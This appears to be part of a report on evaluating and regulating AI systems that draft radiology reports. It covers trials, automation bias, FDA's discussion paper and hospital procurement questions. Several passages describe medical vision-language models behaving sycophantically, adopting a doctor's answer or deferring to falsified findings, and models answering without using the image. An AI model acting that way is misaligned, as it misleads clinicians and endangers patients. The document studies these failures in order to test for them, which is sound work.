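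Mosaic measured radiologists' speed in live use and found that it rose by 31 per cent on X-rays and more than 27 per cent on CT, compared with the same radiologists' earlier performance. The figures cover only radiologists who had read at least 50 exams with drafted reports, so they exclude anyone who gave up before then. Some of the gain may also come from other changes, such as new reporting software. More than 2,200 radiologists at Mosaic's parent company have moved to that software since April 2025, according to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*.

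The large sample and blinded panels make it credible that the models found real abnormalities that radiologists had missed. But the developer designed the study, ran it on its own models and chose what to announce. Its parent company, Radiology Partners, runs the radiology practice that uses the models. The evidence is strong enough to justify an independent trial but can't replace one. The announcement also has no results for consistency, image swaps or social pressure.

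Mosaic may already hold some of the missing evidence. By 22 October 2026, its models had drafted findings for nearly 8 million exams. To detect over-reliance, the company tracks how often radiologists keep or change them. If it compared those decisions with later scans or diagnoses, it could estimate how many wrong drafts radiologists accept.

In a separate project, Cognita Imaging has a $1.29 million FDA contract to test whether several language models can act as a "jury" that evaluates reports on about a million exams. Radiologists will review the clinically important disagreements. This process may miss findings that both the draft and the original report omit, because there would be no disagreement to review.

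### Trials of drafted reports

Two peer-reviewed studies followed radiologists who used AI-drafted reports in live care. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of 11,980 X-rays from Northwestern's 12-hospital system. Radiologists read one set with drafts, and the same radiologists had read the other before they started using the model. The average time per report fell by 15.5 per cent, from 189 to 160 seconds. Colleagues who didn't use the model showed no such change, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the drop.

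Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as the model's drafts, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Radiologists issued about the same number of later corrections, 16 before the model was introduced and 17 with it. Neither result can rule out rare harm. Even if the raters had found no dangerous error in the 400 assisted reports, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.75 per cent. The later corrections include only errors that somebody noticed.

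The radiologists edited the drafts, typically making about 31 word changes per 100 words for chest X-rays. This count doesn't distinguish corrected mistakes from changes of style. The model also receives the name of the radiologist who will read the X-ray, presumably so it can match their style. The name is irrelevant to the diagnosis, so a tester could change only the name and check whether the findings stay the same.

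Huang and colleagues also ran a pneumothorax alert silently on 97,651 X-rays. It flagged 78, of which 56 showed a pneumothorax according to the radiologist's report. It caught 24 (73 per cent) of the 33 X-rays that met the criteria for an urgent alert. Nearly all of the nine it missed were small or uncertain. In one case, the first reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the emergency department discharged the patient and had to call them back six hours later. Silent running can reveal such missed opportunities, but the researchers took the radiologist's final report as the truth, so a pneumothorax that both the alert and the radiologist missed would again go undetected.

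In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without AI-drafted reports. One radiologist from each group reported on each of 296 patients, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before release. Five experts rated the quality of the assisted reports at 4.36 out of 5 and the unassisted reports at 4.12. Assisted radiologists were 18.3 per cent faster. When the experts had to choose between the two reports for a patient, a majority preferred the assisted one in 54.3 per cent of cases.

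The assisted group diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4 per cent of patients and the unassisted group in 36.1 per cent. Both groups read the same X-rays, so for at least 48 patients one group or the other must have been wrong. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts made junior radiologists more confident, so that they reported definite rather than "possible" bronchitis. Without an independent diagnosis, there is no way to tell whether the additional pneumonia diagnoses were correct.

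The study also excluded poor-quality images and patients with earlier chest X-rays. So it couldn't show whether readers would catch a draft that described an unreadable image or repeated an old finding, two of the failures found in laboratory tests.

Some studies report much larger time savings. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median time to produce a chest X-ray report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For normal X-rays it fell to 12 seconds, and a quarter of those reports took 8 seconds or less. A radiologist may be able to confirm a normal X-ray that quickly, but the time alone can't show whether the radiologist checked the image or only the text.

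Higher acceptance of AI drafts is just as ambiguous. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) describes a study in which interpretation times fell by about a quarter and physicians accepted more of the drafts as the trial went on. The physicians may have learnt when the model was reliable or stopped checking its drafts. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, cites a more encouraging reader study that measured accuracy as well as speed. With AI drafts, reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and radiologists detected several types of abnormality more often, although the corresponding author worked for the developer.

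### When the suggestion is wrong

Trials of ordinary use may contain few wrong drafts, and average results don't show how clinicians handle them. In experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, researchers knowingly give clinicians wrong suggestions.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

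| Readers | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions overstates the harm, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and the gap therefore includes the help from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones.

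A more recent experiment included unaided reading. It used 60 mammograms, and the AI gave a false-negative result on 14 of them (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that false-negative suggestions reduced the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, from 71 to 39 per cent. Readers also looked at those images less often and for less time. This matters for drafted reports because a reader who has stopped searching the image is unlikely to notice what the draft omits.

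Other tasks show smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment on reading X-rays, AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Using the figures for all readers, an AI that was right only 27 per cent of the time would still raise average accuracy slightly (0.27 × 13.4 is more than 0.73 × 4.8). A study that reports only the average can therefore show a benefit even though the AI makes readers less accurate when it is wrong.

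According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. So a buyer can't apply an acceptance rate from mammography to chest X-ray drafts.

Explanations may not protect readers either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians' accuracy was 61.7 per cent with a systematically biased AI and 63.9 per cent when the AI also explained its predictions, which was not a significant difference. A VLM's fluent text might mislead readers further by conveying more confidence than the evidence justifies. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but identifies no study that tested it directly.

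### When doctor and model confirm each other

Readers in these experiments couldn't argue with the AI. With a conversational VLM, a doctor can state an opinion, and a sycophantic model may agree with it. The doctor may then treat the agreement as independent support.

In the earlier example, a doctor is right 90 per cent of the time and a model 80 per cent of the time. If they answer separately and their errors are independent, they agree in 74 of 100 yes-or-no cases and are both right in 72 of them, so an answer they agree on has a 97 per cent chance of being right. If the model always adopts the doctor's answer, they agree in all 100 cases and are right in 90. Their agreement then adds no information, but a doctor who doesn't know that the model is copying may be as confident as if it had answered independently.

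Researchers have measured parts of this process separately. The pressure tests cover the model's side, as does a pilot audit, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), which reports that an AI agent's deference to false findings depended on their claimed source. The audit was designed to mirror a human experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. By the audit's own account, its comparison was less clean than theirs.

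*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why radiology residents revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The paper calls this possible "passive reassurance", because residents can become more confident without looking at the image again.

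None of these studies measured the two effects together. To do so, researchers could ask doctors for a first opinion on each image, with the doctors randomly split into two groups. The model would answer before receiving the doctor's opinion in the first group and after receiving it in the second. If doctors in the second group were more confident but no more accurate than those in the first, that would be evidence of false reassurance.

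A drafting product usually writes its draft before the radiologist gives an opinion, so the main danger is that the radiologist accepts a wrong draft. Sycophancy becomes a danger if the radiologist can question the draft, or if the prompt already contains another doctor's diagnosis.

### The missing link to clinical errors

None of the trials and experiments above relates a model's flip rate or resistance rate to the errors that clinicians make when they use it. Regulators and buyers therefore cannot use them to estimate how many missed pneumothoraces a ten-point difference in flip rates would lead to. Someone may have studied this link elsewhere, but the general evidence on safety is thin. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review from September 2026, found that studies seldom report on safety, human oversight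 or workflow.

The link could be weak, because a radiologist may easily spot the kinds of mistakes that rewording causes. But it could be strong if flips are most common on ambiguous images, where the radiologist is also least certain and most likely to rely on the draft. Multiplying the average flip rate by the average acceptance rate would then underestimate the harm. Suppose a model makes an error in 20 per cent of difficult cases and readers accept half of those errors, while in easy cases the figures are 2 and 5 per cent. If a fifth of cases are difficult, about 2.1 per cent of signed reports contain a model error. Multiplying the overall error and acceptance rates, 5.6 and 14 per cent, gives only 0.8 per cent.

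Researchers could combine two designs to estimate how one product's sensitivity to harmless changes affects signed reports. In silent running, they would repeat each case with a harmless change, such as a different radiologist's name in the prompt, and record how often a correct finding disappeared from the draft. In a reader study, they would then randomly give radiologists either the correct or the faulty draft of the same case and count the findings missing from the signed reports. Both drafts would come from the product itself, so the errors would be more realistic than planted ones.

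Until such studies exist, a bad laboratory result deserves more weight than a good one. A model that gives contradictory answers about the same X-ray is wrong at least once, and a model whose answers don't depend on the X-ray can't serve as a second reader. Neither conclusion requires a clinical trial. A good result shows only that a particular failure was rare under the test conditions, not that clinicians will do better with the product, and they may do worse. The pilot audit of AI agents cites a population-scale study of computer-aided detection in mammography, in which accuracy was lower with the software than without it (0.871 against 0.919 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

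## How regulators can use the tests

A regulator has to decide which test results a manufacturer must supply before selling a product, and what the manufacturer must keep checking afterwards. FDA hasn't settled this for generative devices. In its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, it describes some possible approaches and asks 26 questions about them. FDA says the paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance and sets no evidence requirements. The agency also takes no position on whether it has the legal power to adopt these approaches.

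The paper is still the best indication of what FDA might ask for. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA centre responsible for it, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That could take years. The law firm alert Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came only years later. In the meantime, FDA made policy through individual decisions, such as authorising the first predetermined change control plans. Its decision on the first report drafter could set a precedent in the same way.

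### Why software that reads X-rays is a device

FDA regulates software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, and some software that supports clinical decisions does not meet it. FDA explained which software qualifies in guidance it updated in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

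The statute exempts decision-support software only if it is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, and guidance can't change that requirement. A product that drafts a report from an X-ray is therefore a device, even if a radiologist reviews every word. A tool that only shortens a radiologist's dictated findings doesn't analyse the image, so it could be exempt.

### The two axes of risk

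FDA's possible framework places each function of a product on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's detailed account, gives four levels for the first axis:

- non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease;
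- information that directs action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care;
- action under a clinician's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The second axis runs from limited to severe harm. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain carries high risk, although in both cases the software only provides information. If software acted on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

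*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes with ISO 14971, a risk-management standard for medical devices that considers how probable and how severe a harm is. When software acts more independently, people have fewer chances to catch its mistakes, so harm becomes more probable.

The FDA treats the step from informing to directing as gradual. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive by being more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive.

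The framework isn't ready to use. Covington points out that FDA doesn't say how much evidence it would expect for each combination of independence and harm, or how the combinations relate to the three existing classes of medical device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but warns that manufacturers could place similar products differently. It asks FDA for objective criteria and worked examples. It also fears that a small difference in placement could bring a much heavier burden, which would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries.

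### Ten elements to benchmark

The FDA is considering a two-part evaluation modelled on how doctors qualify. *Benchmarking* would test the finished product outside clinical care, and *clinical confirmation* would test it under real or clinically representative conditions. Innolitics lists ten elements for benchmarking, and a device's intended use and risk would determine which ones apply.

| Element | Examples of what FDA would test |
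|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising danger and escalating | Too much reassurance; too little or too much escalation |
| S.2 Staying within scope | Manipulative prompts; excessive refusal |
| S.3 Calibration and deferral to clinicians | False confidence |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines; special groups of patients |
| E.2 Gathering and analysing information | Settling on a diagnosis too early |
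| E.3 Quantities and measurements | Doses; unit conversions; implausible values |
| E.4 Communication | Clarity for the reader; automation bias |
| R.1 Robustness, reliability, reproducibility | Repeated runs; paraphrases; input order; long conversations |
| R.2 Subgroup performance | Demographic groups; accents; literacy levels |
| A.1 Conduct of agents | Recognising tool errors; human checks before irreversible steps |

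R.1 covers the repeat, paraphrase and reordering tests almost exactly. After a public meeting in November 2024, FDA's advisory committee on digital health had already recommended that manufacturers report repeatability, reproducibility, hallucination rates and stress-test results before marketing, according to FDA's summary. To make the R.1 results comparable, FDA would have to specify whether manufacturers should report the per-paraphrase or the any-paraphrase flip rate, and ask for results from identical repeats as well.

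S.3 covers calibration and abstention. Manufacturers should also measure both under pressure, because Geduk and colleagues found that models' stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones once a specialist had contradicted the models. R.2 covers differences between groups of patients. For models that read images, it should also cover differences between X-ray views and between scanners, since Gemma relied on the marked findings much less in X-rays taken from the front.

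The most serious gap is that none of the ten elements, as Innolitics describes them, covers grounding, meaning whether the answer depends on the image. Many of the examples seem to be written for chatbots. A model that ignores the X-ray could get excellent results on repeated and paraphrased questions, as LLaVA-Rad did on PadChest. FDA could close the gap by requiring a test under E.1 that swaps the image for one with the opposite finding, to check whether the product performs its task at all.

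Innolitics' account doesn't mention sycophancy by name, although over-reassurance in S.1, emotional manipulation in S.2 and long conversations in R.1 come close to it. A manufacturer could cover all three without testing what happens when a senior radiologist disputes a correct reading, or when someone rightly corrects a wrong one. S.1 covers both under- and over-escalation, and under S.2 a product could fail by refusing too much as well as by leaving its scope. The same principle of testing for errors in both directions would require corrupting and corrective flip rates together.

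### Worked example: a chest X-ray report drafter

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell software that drafts the findings from adult chest X-rays for a radiologist to check and sign. The software's position on the first axis depends on how the hospital uses the draft.

| Use of the same model | Position on the first axis | Who can catch a missed pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist checks the draft against the X-ray and signs it | Information, more directive if the draft recommends treatment | The radiologist, before anyone acts |
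| An emergency doctor sees the draft before a radiologist does | Closer to directing action | The emergency doctor, who is less expert; the radiologist, perhaps too late |
| The software releases reports it considers normal | Fully autonomous | Nobody, until the patient gets worse |

On the second axis, all three uses belong near the severe end, because a patient whose pneumothorax goes unreported can deteriorate at home. FDA hasn't published a placement for such a product, and others may disagree with this one. The Chamber wants the second axis to reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output, which would move the radiologist's version towards limited harm. But review reduces the chance that a mistake reaches the patient, not the severity of the harm if it does. If the first axis already accounts for supervision, the Chamber's proposal would count the same safeguard twice. Reviewers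 also miss mistakes. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

For the first use in the table, the manufacturer would need at least the following tests.

| Element | Test | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| R.1 | Draft each report several times, then change only the radiologist's name, the wording of the referral note or the order of earlier reports | A correct finding disappears |
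| E.1 | Swap in an X-ray with the opposite finding; pair an old report with a newer X-ray that differs from it | The draft keeps the old finding |
| E.2 | Put a wrong diagnosis in the referral note, and in other cases a correct one in the same words | The draft adopts both, or ignores both |
| S.1 | Add a reassuring note to an X-ray with an urgent finding | The draft plays down the finding |
| S.2 | Supply no image, a child's X-ray or an unreadable one | The software drafts a normal report |
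| S.3 | Compare findings called "possible" with findings stated as definite | The definite ones are right no more often |
| E.3 | Repeat measurements, such as the width of a nodule | The size changes between runs |
| E.4 | Give radiologists some wrong drafts | They sign them |
| R.2 | Compare patient groups, X-ray views and scanners | One group has far more missed findings |

The radiologist doesn't ask the software a question, so the rewording test applies to the referral note instead. If the product also let radiologists challenge the draft in a chat window, testing it would require a full set of false and true corrections. A.1 would matter only if the software took actions of its own, such as fetching records or alerting the emergency department.

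### How many cases, and what counts as a pass

The FDA would expect the manufacturer to set its methods, scoring rules and acceptance criteria before testing. Lenz objects that the paper contains nothing on how a manufacturer should derive those criteria for a product whose outputs vary. Lenz considers this a more basic question than how to assess the product.

Once a regulator sets a limit on failures, statistics can determine how many test cases are needed. Suppose FDA accepted that a harmless change to the referral note may remove a correctly reported pneumothorax in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. If the software loses none in 299 independent cases, the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident of meeting the limit, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. If it loses one, the manufacturer needs about 470 cases. Showing the same thing separately for 20 findings would take nearly 6,000 positive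 cases, even with no failures. A limit of 2 per cent would halve the number. Statistics can't determine whether 1 or 2 per cent is acceptable, because that depends on how dangerous the lost finding is and how often radiologists would notice that it was missing.

FDA is considering either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice" as the comparator for text with no single correct version. The second is a weaker standard for a hospital whose radiologists are better than the median, because a product could pass and still make more mistakes than they do.

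Clinical confirmation could take five forms: retrospective evaluation, silent running ("shadow deployment"), clinicians judging real cases, a prospective study, and conversations with actors playing patients. The last has little relevance to a product that drafts radiology reports. FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. As the law firms and Innolitics describe them, none of the five is specifically a reader study using drafts with errors, either planted or made by the model. FDA should ask for such a study for this product, to find out whether radiologists catch the errors.

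### Less evidence before marketing, more monitoring after it

The paper received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. One of the most important questions is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before marketing if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards.

Innolitics, a consultancy, supports relying less on studies before marketing and more on monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before marketing tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can be too expensive for a small company, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with this kind of testing and has lobbied FDA for the change since 2024, so it isn't a neutral source, but its point about versions and patient groups is sound. The medical ethicist Kellie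 Owens also welcomed the attention to monitoring and told MedTech Dive that the current standards are looser than they should be.

Not all manufacturers want more monitoring. In an earlier FDA consultation, the device industry group AdvaMed opposed universal requirements and argued that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance, MedTech Dive reported. Lenz is sceptical because, in her firm's experience, FDA has been reluctant in practice to let data collected after a device is marketed fill gaps in the evidence, though it has said before that such data could.

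The trade would work better for some failures than for others. FDA mentions three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for declining performance. Suppose the software produces 100,000 drafts a month and misses an obvious pneumothorax in 1 of every 1,000, affecting about 100 patients a month. Clinicians who reviewed 500 drafts that month would have only a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one of these misses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Monitoring based on radiologists' edits would do worse if the radiologists tended to accept the omissions.

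FDA could reasonably leave some questions about new sites and later versions to monitoring, but it has little reason to wait for monitoring to find a failure that an image swap would reveal in an afternoon. Paraphrase, swap and pressure tests are cheap compared with a clinical trial, and the manufacturer can run them before any patient is exposed to the model.

Commentators differ on how far FDA could go under current law. Lenz thinks the ideas for premarket review fit existing processes but those for monitoring may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the approach as a whole would almost certainly require new legislation. A similar disagreement followed the 2024 advisory meeting, when AdvaMed told FDA that its existing powers were sufficient and the American College of Radiology asked it to update its pathways, according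 to RAPS. The college later announced that it was preparing a response to the 2026 paper. The American Hospital Association sent FDA its recommendations on 19 October, the closing date, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

### Leaked and saturated benchmarks

Innolitics reports that the FDA recognises three weaknesses of public benchmarks. The test cases may have been in the model's training data (*contamination*). The best models may all score so highly that the benchmark no longer separates them (*saturation*). The cases also may not represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the product.

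Contamination can make a model look better than it is. If a model has memorised the answers to 20 per cent of the test cases and gets 70 per cent of the others right, it scores 76 per cent on the test but would score 70 per cent on new patients. The risk is substantial for medical VLMs, because developers train on the same public collections that researchers use to build tests, such as MIMIC-CXR and VQA-RAD.

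Behavioural tests only partly protect against memorisation. If a model has memorised the answer that goes with a question, an image swap will expose it, because the answer stays the same when the finding changes. But if it has memorised the X-rays themselves, swapping one public X-ray for another won't help, because it may have memorised the answers for both. A model may also repeat a memorised answer when the question is reworded, which would make it look consistent, and developers can train on published paraphrases. The safest test therefore uses recent, unpublished X-rays and rewordings the developer hasn't seen.

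FDA is considering whether qualified independent organisations could maintain test sets and run parts of the assessment. Innolitics sees this as a step towards a common exam, which would let reviewers compare products directly. A common exam has to stay secret to be useful, and each use gives developers a little more information about it. The organisation running it could replace some cases every year and report results on old and new cases separately. If the new cases are as difficult as the old ones, a product that does much better on the old ones has probably benefited from a leak.

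The Chamber wants FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. It also dislikes certifying a product's general "competency" and prefers tests of specific tasks. Behavioural tests suit that preference because a flip rate or swap difference is always measured on a particular task.

### Language models as graders

Experts can't read every draft when a manufacturer tests thousands of cases in several versions. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) lists grading by another model as one of three main approaches, alongside benchmarks and human evaluation, and says choosing between them means trading off rigour, practicality and scale. FDA appears open to using models as graders. It would expect adjudicators to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, and Innolitics quotes a sentence that extends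 this to an adjudicator that "is itself an LLM".

For example, Innolitics proposes that experts annotate 1,000 reports and that a language model trained on those judgements grade the other 9,000. In an earlier proposal to the FDA, it suggested that radiologists and engineers audit the grader, with an acceptance rate above 95 per cent.

An overall agreement rate like that isn't enough when serious errors are rare. If 2 per cent of 10,000 drafts contain a serious error, a grader that approves every draft will agree with the experts 98 per cent of the time and find none of the 200 errors. FDA would need two figures, the share of faulty drafts that the grader catches and the share of sound drafts that it wrongly flags. With both, a tester can correct the result:

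- True error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose 200 of 10,000 drafts are faulty, and the grader catches 90 per cent of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the sound ones. It will flag 180 faulty drafts and 294 sound ones, or 4.74 per cent of the total. The formula gives (4.74 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), which is 2 per cent, the true rate. The correction works only if the grader performs equally well on the drafts the experts didn't check. A manufacturer should therefore draw the experts' sample at random and repeat the check whenever the grader or the product changes.

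It may also not be enough for the grader and the product to come from different companies. If both derive from the same foundation model, they could share blind spots. A grader that receives only text also can't check whether a fluent draft matches the X-ray.

### When the foundation model changes

A product can change when its manufacturer updates it or when the supplier of its foundation model updates the model, possibly without the manufacturer's knowledge. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is considering a range of controls, from having the manufacturer document some changes in its own quality system to requiring FDA's authorisation before others. A predetermined change control plan could cover anticipated changes, but Hall Render notes that changes to generative systems are difficult to specify fully in advance.

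Current rules leave a gap because, as Lenz explains, a design change triggers new verification, but a generative product's performance may drift without any identifiable change. In 2024 Innolitics proposed rerunning a standard test every night to catch a supplier's unannounced update, and asked FDA whether this would be sufficient. FDA has now asked the whole industry about the general problem in one of its 26 questions.

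FDA's idea of repeating the original benchmarks after a change is sensible, but average scores alone can hide changes because corrupting and corrective flips can cancel out. The manufacturer should compare the versions case by case, count both kinds of flip, and subtract the disagreement between identical runs of the old version. It should also repeat the image swaps and pressure tests. A change control plan could, for example, allow an update without a new submission only if the rate of corrupting flips stays within a fixed limit for every urgent finding and the swap difference does not fall.

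Manufacturers often know little about the foundation models they use, so FDA proposes a voluntary *master file*, in which the supplier would give the agency confidential information about the model. FDA could consult it when reviewing any product whose manufacturer has the supplier's permission to refer to the file. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared it in MedTech Dive to the file that a maker of gel capsules can submit so that FDA can assess a drug without the drug company learning how the capsule is made.

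According to Hall Render, the file could include the sources of the training data, the model's known failures, results for subgroups and commitments about updates. The training sources would be particularly useful, because FDA could use them to identify which public benchmarks the model was trained on. With a commitment to announce updates, the manufacturer would know when to repeat its tests.

The file would not authorise the foundation model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective. FDA recognises that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". A general-purpose AI company may earn little from medical devices and see no reason to take part. Because the file would be confidential, a hospital that wants to know whether the model trained on a certain test set would have no right to see it.

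Some companies are avoiding these problems for now by building tools that the FDA doesn't regulate, such as administrative software. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig", Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive. Aidoc makes one of the report drafters with Breakthrough designation, and its chief executive, Elad Walach, called guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical.

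### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Binding requirements in European law could support some of these tests, though they leave the details open. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires software to be repeatable and reliable in line with its intended use. It would be hard to argue that a model with a high flip rate on identical repeats meets this requirement.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those from interaction with people, so a manufacturer could use pressure tests as evidence of compliance. The article sets no maximum flip rate and doesn't mention sycophancy or dependence on the image. As adopted in 2024, the Act classifies a medical device with AI as high-risk if it needs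 an independent conformity assessment, which would include most software that informs a diagnosis. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices, and manufacturers need to check the current dates and scope because the EU amended the Act in 2026.

The UK is still working out how to regulate AI in healthcare, and in 2025 its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a national commission to advise on new rules. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with manufacturers on the regulatory problems that particular AI products raise. The Airlock would be a practical place to try out acceptance criteria for image swaps and true corrections before any regulator makes them compulsory.

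## How hospitals can use the tests when buying

A hospital considering buying a report drafter can start with published tests, but few of them cover the behaviours described so far. In *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan, Karimi and colleagues (2026) found 34 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to March 2026 that tested a medical VLM for something beyond accuracy. Some of these studies tested several things.

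| Quality tested | Studies (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Robustness | 14 |
| Hallucination | 9 |
| Performance on data from a different source | 6 |
| Visual grounding | 5 |
| Interpretability | 4 |
| Fairness | 4 |
| Calibration and uncertainty | 2 |
| Safety | 2 |

Only 5 of the 34 studies checked whether the model's answers depended on the image. A buyer who reads one of the other 29 can't tell whether the model used the X-rays or answered from the text. The counts leave out 29 preprints that the reviewers tracked separately, so they under-represent the newest tests.

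The review proposes the eight-item Minimum Trustworthiness Evaluation Checklist (MiTEC) to help authors, reviewers and regulators judge whether an evaluation goes beyond accuracy. It responds to the gaps found in the review, the largest of which were in image-reliance controls, calibration, fairness and safeguards for deployment. Hospitals could ask vendors to complete it too, since a vendor would have to admit which tests it hadn't done. But a completed checklist can't show whether the results were good enough for a particular use. The journal accepted the paper only in late October 2026, so few vendors will have completed the checklist. The review also doesn't list consistency or sycophancy among the qualities it counted, and a buyer should ask about both, whatever checklist the vendor uses.

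### What a public table of flip rates can tell a buyer

Buyers can look up flip rates for some models. SAIL Lab (2026), the University of New Haven group that created PSF-Med, tested current general-purpose models in August on the 500 hardest yes-or-no questions from each of its three X-ray collections. In the set from Hanoi, the right answer to every question is "yes", so a model's share of "yes" answers is the share of findings it detected.

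| Model | Per-paraphrase flip rate | Findings detected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 10.6% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive thinking | 13.5% | 32.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.2% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.7% | 35.8% |

A buyer who chose the model with the lowest flip rate would get GPT-5-mini, which missed 96 per cent of the findings. It was stable here mostly because it nearly always answered "no". The detection figures can also mislead, because a model that answered "yes" to everything would score 100 per cent.

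SAIL Lab has also measured how often GPT-5-mini changes its answers when a question is repeated word for word. The original paper did not measure this, and SAIL Lab has done so for no other model. On the Boston questions, GPT-5-mini changed 11.2 per cent of its answers when the question was reworded and 7.5 per cent when it was repeated exactly. Random variation could therefore account for most of the 11.2 per cent.

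Published figures can also change. RadFM's flip rate on MIMIC-CXR is 13.7 per cent in SAIL Lab's current table but 36.8 per cent in the paper, probably because the table uses a different selection of questions. In August, the lab also replaced a results file that had listed GPT-5-mini's answers under the name GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer who cites such a table should note its date and the exact model version. SAIL Lab's table includes none of the report-drafting products with the FDA's Breakthrough designation, so it is more useful for judging a foundation model than for choosing a product.

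### Questions for the tender

A hospital has its best chance of getting unpublished results during the tender, because vendors want the sale. It should ask for counts as well as percentages, since "3 per cent" could mean 3 cases in 100 or 300 in 10,000.

| Ask for | Reason |
|---|---|
| The version tested, including the foundation model and system prompt | Results for another version may not apply |
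| The flip rate, the number of rewordings per case and the rate for identical repeats | The first figure means little without the other two |
| The share of findings that changed after same-finding and opposite-finding image swaps | A stable model may be ignoring the image |
| Corrupting and corrective flip rates, with the exact messages used | A model may resist true corrections as well as false ones |
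| Sample outputs for missing, unreadable and out-of-scope images | The product should not draft a normal report |
| Missed findings by scanner, X-ray view and patient group | An average can hide a weakness with portable X-rays |
| The source of the test cases | The model may have trained on public ones |
| Any study in which radiologists received wrong drafts | Laboratory tests can't measure how often readers accept them |

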